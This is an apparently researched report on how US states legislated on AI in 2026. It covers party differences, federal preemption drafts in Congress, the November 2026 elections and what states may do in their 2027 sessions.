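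Without Texas and its $3.3 billion allotment, the average allotment for states that passed nothing drops to about $746 million, slightly below the average for states with laws. Removing Montana, Nevada and North Dakota as well would raise it again, because their allotments are smaller than that average. The averages depend too heavily on a few states to show whether money made a difference.

Brennen's figures also add up to about $40.9 billion, nearly the program's whole budget. A better test would compare only the non-deployment funds that states could lose under the order.

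### Where the parties passed similar laws

Party also made almost no difference to whether states enacted laws on companion chatbots, the most active subject of state AI lawmaking in 2026. By 1 July, eight Republican-led states (35 percent) and six Democratic-led states (38 percent) had enacted laws on these or similar chatbots. Excluding the three Republican-led states that had no session raises the Republican-led share to 40 percent.

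By Brennen's count, only California and New York, both Democratic-led, had passed such laws in 2025. Hayden uses a broader definition and lists ten chatbot laws in eight states from 2023 to 2025, including Republican-led Texas, Utah and New Hampshire. By November 2026 legislators in 37 states had introduced about 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

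Chatbot laws are a fairly easy test of Republican independence because child safety is one of the order's exceptions. Laws on health insurers' use of AI are a harder test. At least six new laws restricted that use, including laws in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Bloomberg Government reported that Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill limiting automated decisions about health care claims. Virginia's Democrats had postponed a bill on the same subject to protect the state's broadband funding.

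Both parties also acted on pricing and data centers. Republican-led Nebraska and Democratic-led Connecticut regulated software that changes prices automatically. States enacted 28 data center laws by 1 July, one more than by the same date in 2025. For years such laws had mostly offered tax breaks, but many of the new ones gave states more control. Oklahoma, for example, passed rules to keep other electricity customers from paying the cost of supplying data centers, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment.

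The parties mostly reached these results separately. Sponsors from both parties backed 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2026, compared with 32 percent in 2025. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11 percent to 7 percent. Sponsorship understates agreement, though, because legislators often vote for bills they didn't sponsor, as the lopsided votes in Utah and Illinois showed.

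### Where party still matters

The parties differ most clearly on safety duties for companies that build frontier models. All three states that have enacted such duties (California, New York and Illinois) are Democratic-led.

Republicans did propose frontier AI duties. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists bills on catastrophic risks from AI models in three Republican-led states (Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah), two Democratic-led states (Illinois and Massachusetts) and Michigan, which has divided government. None of the bills in the Republican-led states became law with its frontier duties intact.

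The parties differed more in what their states enacted than in what their legislators proposed. The White House reportedly lobbied over all three of those Republican bills, so this difference is the strongest sign in the national figures that party and federal pressure worked together. But the evidence is only three bills, and no Republican-led state had enacted such duties before the order either.

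Algorithmic discrimination also divided the parties, but by 2026 Democrats were pulling back from regulating it too. Colorado, a Democratic-led state, had the only comprehensive law on the subject and replaced it in May. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that all of the dozens of comprehensive bills introduced in 2025 failed. They attributed the shift partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs. The order can't have caused those failures, because legislatures rejected the bills before Trump signed it.

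Republicans often wanted stricter age-verification rules than Democrats did. Brennen found that Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Democratic-led New York and Washington, by contrast, require chatbots to remind users every three hours during a conversation that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState.

The split is only a tendency. Hayden notes that New Hampshire's Republican-led government passed a chatbot law without age checks, and the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists age checks in a Michigan bill by Democratic Senator Dayna Polehanki. Still, the split complicates the idea that Republican states simply followed the president's call for "minimally burdensome" rules, because verifying every user's age can burden a company more than displaying a reminder.

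### The same divide before the order

Many of these differences predate the order. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa describe a University of Florida analysis of AI bills from 2025. It found that Democratic-leaning coastal states such as California and New York were more likely to regulate how companies and agencies manage AI, for example through risk reports. Conservative states focused on particular harms, such as child exploitation, election interference and the misuse of biometric data. Much of the legislation was bipartisan.

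The analysis also shows that the number of bills a state considers is a poor guide to what it passes. New York considered 76 bills on the five most common topics and passed relatively few. Texas led on child safety and biometrics, including deepfakes, with 19 bills, and passed five.

Hayden's memo covers a longer period, from 2023 to 2025. States enacted 276 AI-related laws in those years, but only 33, from 12 states, placed specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI. Only a few of those 12 states were Republican-led. Deepfake laws were far more common, with 82 in 38 states. Hayden wants any federal law to leave room for state protections, and so has a reason to stress agreement among the states, but the memo's figures also show that the heavier duties came mostly from Democratic-led states before Trump's order.

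Brennen and colleagues expected the divide to grow. In their 2025 report, written before Trump signed the order, they predicted that states would become either "passengers," which follow the administration's priorities, or "bulwarks," which work against them. They also thought some Republican-led states might slow their work on AI regulation.

The prediction was fairly good for frontier models but less accurate for chatbots and consumer protection, where Brennen found the parties moving closer together in 2026. Virginia doesn't fit either label, since Democratic leaders there opposed much of the administration's agenda but postponed bills because of its threats.

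### Why counts can't isolate the order's effect

Even a perfect count of laws would miss much of what the order might have changed. Virginia's HB 797 counts as one law even though legislators reduced it to a study, and Utah is counted among the states that acted in 2026 even though its House abandoned HB 286.

Bills that nobody filed are even harder to find. Legislators across the country introduced so many AI bills that they probably did not stop writing them, but the total can't show whether a particular senator in Louisiana or Missouri decided not to file one.

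There is also no comparison group, because Trump's order applied to all 50 states at once. Comparing 2026 with 2025 doesn't solve this because other conditions also changed. Four legislatures did not meet, others had shorter sessions, and many members were campaigning for the November elections. Brennen and colleagues had warned before the order that these conditions might slow lawmaking in 2026.

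The 2026 shares by party also cannot show whether the order held Republicans back more than Democrats without both parties' shares from earlier years, preferably including 2024, when the same legislatures were out of session. Similar shares in 2026 could mean that the order affected neither party, that it discouraged both equally, or that Republicans had been ahead and lost their lead.

Pluribus News concluded in *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* (2026) that Trump's efforts probably changed the types of bills that passed but did little to reduce their number. Brennen's figures are consistent with this, since they show states turning toward child safety and data centers, two of the order's carve-outs.

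But Brennen thinks both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. The 2025 report had predicted a focus on child safety and AI, and several teenagers' deaths had given legislators a reason to act on chatbots. States also passed more consumer protection rules in 2026, even though the order does not exempt such rules by name. If fear of the order had mainly determined what states regulated, those rules should have become less common.

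### What voters in each party wanted

Public opinion doesn't explain why Republican leaders were more willing to stop AI bills. In a Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults in February 2026, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). NPR cited the poll as showing more support among Republicans, but the difference is too small to be sure of that, because the margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and would be larger for each party. The poll is much better evidence that the two parties' voters had similar views.

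Other surveys had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a May Fox News poll (2026), 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats gave priority to protecting the public interest.

Republican support predated the order. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey from August 2025, found that majorities of both parties favored five proposals for federal AI rules. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation but still supported the proposals.

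A week after Trump signed the order, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to developing AI, but that they disagreed about who should regulate it. A Republican who wants strict rules for chatbots may still want Congress, rather than the states, to write them, as Florida's Speaker Perez does.

Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23 percent of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle it, 25 percent trusted Republicans more, and a majority trusted neither or didn't know. A Republican legislator who supported an AI bill therefore had little reason to fear that voters would see it as a Democratic cause.

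## Congress, the November elections and the 2027 sessions, June to December 2026

After most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions, the dispute over state AI laws returned to Congress. On 4 June, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

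Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had motivated her to back the bill.

### Which state laws the June draft would have preempted

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 was much broader because it also covered laws on how people use AI.

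The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorted state laws into three groups:

- **Laws to "federalize."** These were the frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Congress would write similar rules for the whole country, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.
- **Laws to preempt.** California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have blocked that law and part of another, SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.
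- **Laws to preserve.** States could still regulate the deployment and use of AI. People could still bring product liability claims, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labor and privacy would still apply.

Roll Call noted that the bill made no distinction between "federalize" and "preempt," although "federalize" sounds milder. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause would probably have affected the three frontier laws most. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) was therefore probably wrong to report that the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315.

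The federal rules would have been weaker than the state laws in some ways and stronger in others. Companies would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and would no longer have had to disclose their owners to those states. But every six months, outside organizations licensed by the federal government would have judged whether each large developer was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe, a question Illinois's yearly audits don't cover.

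Many state laws also regulate development and use together. Connecticut, for example, lets a companion chatbot interact with minors only if its operator has designed it not to encourage self-destructive behavior. A company might argue that this rule controls how it builds the chatbot. FPF thought laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than laws requiring changes to a model's training or design. The draft could therefore have put some child safety laws in doubt, including in Republican-led states.

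### Who objected

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House leadership, said the draft left out too many issues. He promised that a Democratic commission on AI would propose its own framework by the end of the year, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the unions representing teachers and flight attendants also opposed the draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that a coalition in Trahan's state, including Common Cause Massachusetts and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible, asked her to reconsider preemption.

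Among Republicans, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hadn't reviewed the proposal and that the House would take up AI legislation once it could build consensus.

State legislators also objected, and on 16 June more than 200 of them, from 42 states, asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The letter, published by ARI (2026), warned that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws." This probably exaggerated the effect, because most state rules on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring concern the use of AI. But legislators would have lost the power to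 strengthen frontier rules for three years, however quickly the technology changed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling."

NetChoice, the trade group that had fought Tennessee's frontier rules, had the opposite complaint, telling the Washington Examiner that the audits could expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was also skeptical of any bill that imposed strict requirements on companies. Days before the draft came out, Trump had signed an order setting up only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

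Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the administration was negotiating a different bargain, which would block state AI laws in exchange for three federal measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, was a leading sponsor of the first two, so the offer addressed one of the main Republican objections to preemption. Free speech groups opposed the offer.

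On 23 July the six House members introduced the frontier part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that one aim was still to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. According to FAI, a technology policy think tank, the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

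### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January 2027, the White House will need Democratic votes in both chambers to get a law preempting state AI laws through Congress, which it had failed to do even with Republican majorities.

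Democrats can't write AI policy alone either, because they lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Some Democrats, including Trahan, had been willing to accept preemption in return for federal safety rules. The new Congress could therefore still agree to override state laws, but probably only if it puts something substantial in their place.

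In North Carolina, Democrat Roy Cooper won the seat held by Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium in 2025. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the Democrats' success to voters' frustration with Trump, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of state AI laws.

The biggest state-level change was in Texas, where Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, according to CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026). Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* that Republicans also lost every other statewide race, including those for lieutenant governor and attorney general. Texas will therefore no longer be Republican-led from January, whichever party controls its legislature.

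Florida elected another Republican governor, Byron Donalds, whom Trump had campaigned for. He won by 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*) and will replace Ron DeSantis, the main champion of Florida's AI Bill of Rights. Donalds raised over $150 million more than his opponent (Payne, 2026, *Florida stays red*). The $5 million he had received from a pro-AI political committee was therefore a small part of his advantage. Data centers were a major issue in the race, and a backlash against them had spread through the state.

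Colorado will also have a new governor and attorney general, because term limits barred Jared Polis and Phil Weiser from seeking re-election. Weiser's successor as attorney general will inherit xAI's lawsuit and decide how hard to defend the state's replacement AI law.

### What the governors asked for

On 22 November the National Governors Association published six principles for regulating AI. They were written by a bipartisan council led by Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina and Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Moore had announced the group on 1 October, citing federal inaction, according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). The association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) said the principles should make state rules more consistent and inform the incoming Congress.

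The governors would leave the national and international risks of AI development to Washington. States would keep the power to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, summarized the other main requests:

- Safeguards should respond to credible risks, and governments should review them as the technology changes.
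- Federal and state rules should not conflict, duplicate each other or favor large companies over small ones.
- Workers whose jobs AI disrupts should get help.
- Advanced models should undergo independent safety reviews, and developers should report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

In a Bloomberg interview, the four governors also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards.

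This division of responsibilities resembles the White House's March recommendations, which also treated AI development as a federal matter. But the governors wanted to require independent reviews and reporting by companies, while the administration had chosen voluntary reviews. The principles gave Cox a way to support frontier safety rules without asking Utah to write them. Utah's House had abandoned HB 286, which would have required incident reports.

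The principles are less helpful to California, New York and Illinois, which already regulate frontier developers and would lose the most if Congress completely took over regulating the risks of AI development. None of their governors led the council.

### The bills before Congress in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

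- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. The government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

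None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audits even if Congress required less. Trahan had moved a long way from the June draft, which would have barred states from exceeding the federal rules on development. State legislators and progressive groups had objected first, and the election then made preemption less necessary as a concession to Republicans. It isn't clear whether the objections or the election mattered more to her.

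Trump would still have to sign any of these bills, and his administration has shown no sign of giving up on preemption. It wants Congress to set one national standard and override state laws that burden AI development, while leaving states free to protect children. The December bills would instead add federal duties and leave state ones in place.

If Congress remains deadlocked, the administration will have to rely on the order and persuasion. The Commerce Department can still publish its list of onerous laws, and NTIA can still attach an AI condition to the leftover broadband money. State legislators will therefore begin their 2027 sessions with much of the same uncertainty as a year earlier, although they now know that states with new AI laws did not immediately lose funds.

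### The states that waited

Virginia has the clearest plans for 2027, since Delegate Cliff Hayes has promised new chatbot proposals. Virginia elects its legislators in odd-numbered years, so the November vote did not change the Democratic majorities that postponed the 2026 bills. But every seat in the House of Delegates is up for election in November 2027, which may make delaying child safety bills a second time awkward.

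In September, Kira Allmann, the legislature's technology analyst, was still blaming federal policy for the failed bills. Hayes still doesn't know whether the state will get its leftover broadband money. He could reasonably postpone bills again on the same grounds, though that would be harder to justify now that 16 states have passed chatbot laws in one year.

Virginia also has to decide whether to revive Hayes's plan to license independent safety checkers. FPF pointed out that the June House draft would have created a similar licensing system nationally. Even if Hayes no longer feared losing broadband money, Virginia might now wait for Congress because a federal system would serve the same purpose.

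In Utah, a new companion chatbot bill is more likely to pass than a new version of HB 286. Cox said after the 2026 session that he hoped legislators would try again on chatbots, and the governors' principles support state rules on the use of AI. House Speaker Mike Schultz promised only to keep studying HB 286. Cox can now oppose a state frontier bill without mentioning Trump's order, by citing a division of responsibilities that Democratic governors also accept.

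In Florida, outgoing House Speaker Daniel Perez left the issue to his expected successor, Sam Garrison, in case Congress failed to act. By early December Congress had still not passed a national AI law. Perez's feud with DeSantis won't complicate Garrison's decision, but Trump helped elect the new governor, so a bill like DeSantis's may have lost its strongest supporter as well as its main opponent.

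Texas will hold its first regular session since Trump signed the order. A Democratic attorney general will enforce the state's AI law, HB 149, and decide whether to fight any federal lawsuit over it. Democrats will hold every statewide executive office. If Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin was right that the administration would rather threaten states it saw as Democratic, Texas is a more likely target than it was in February.
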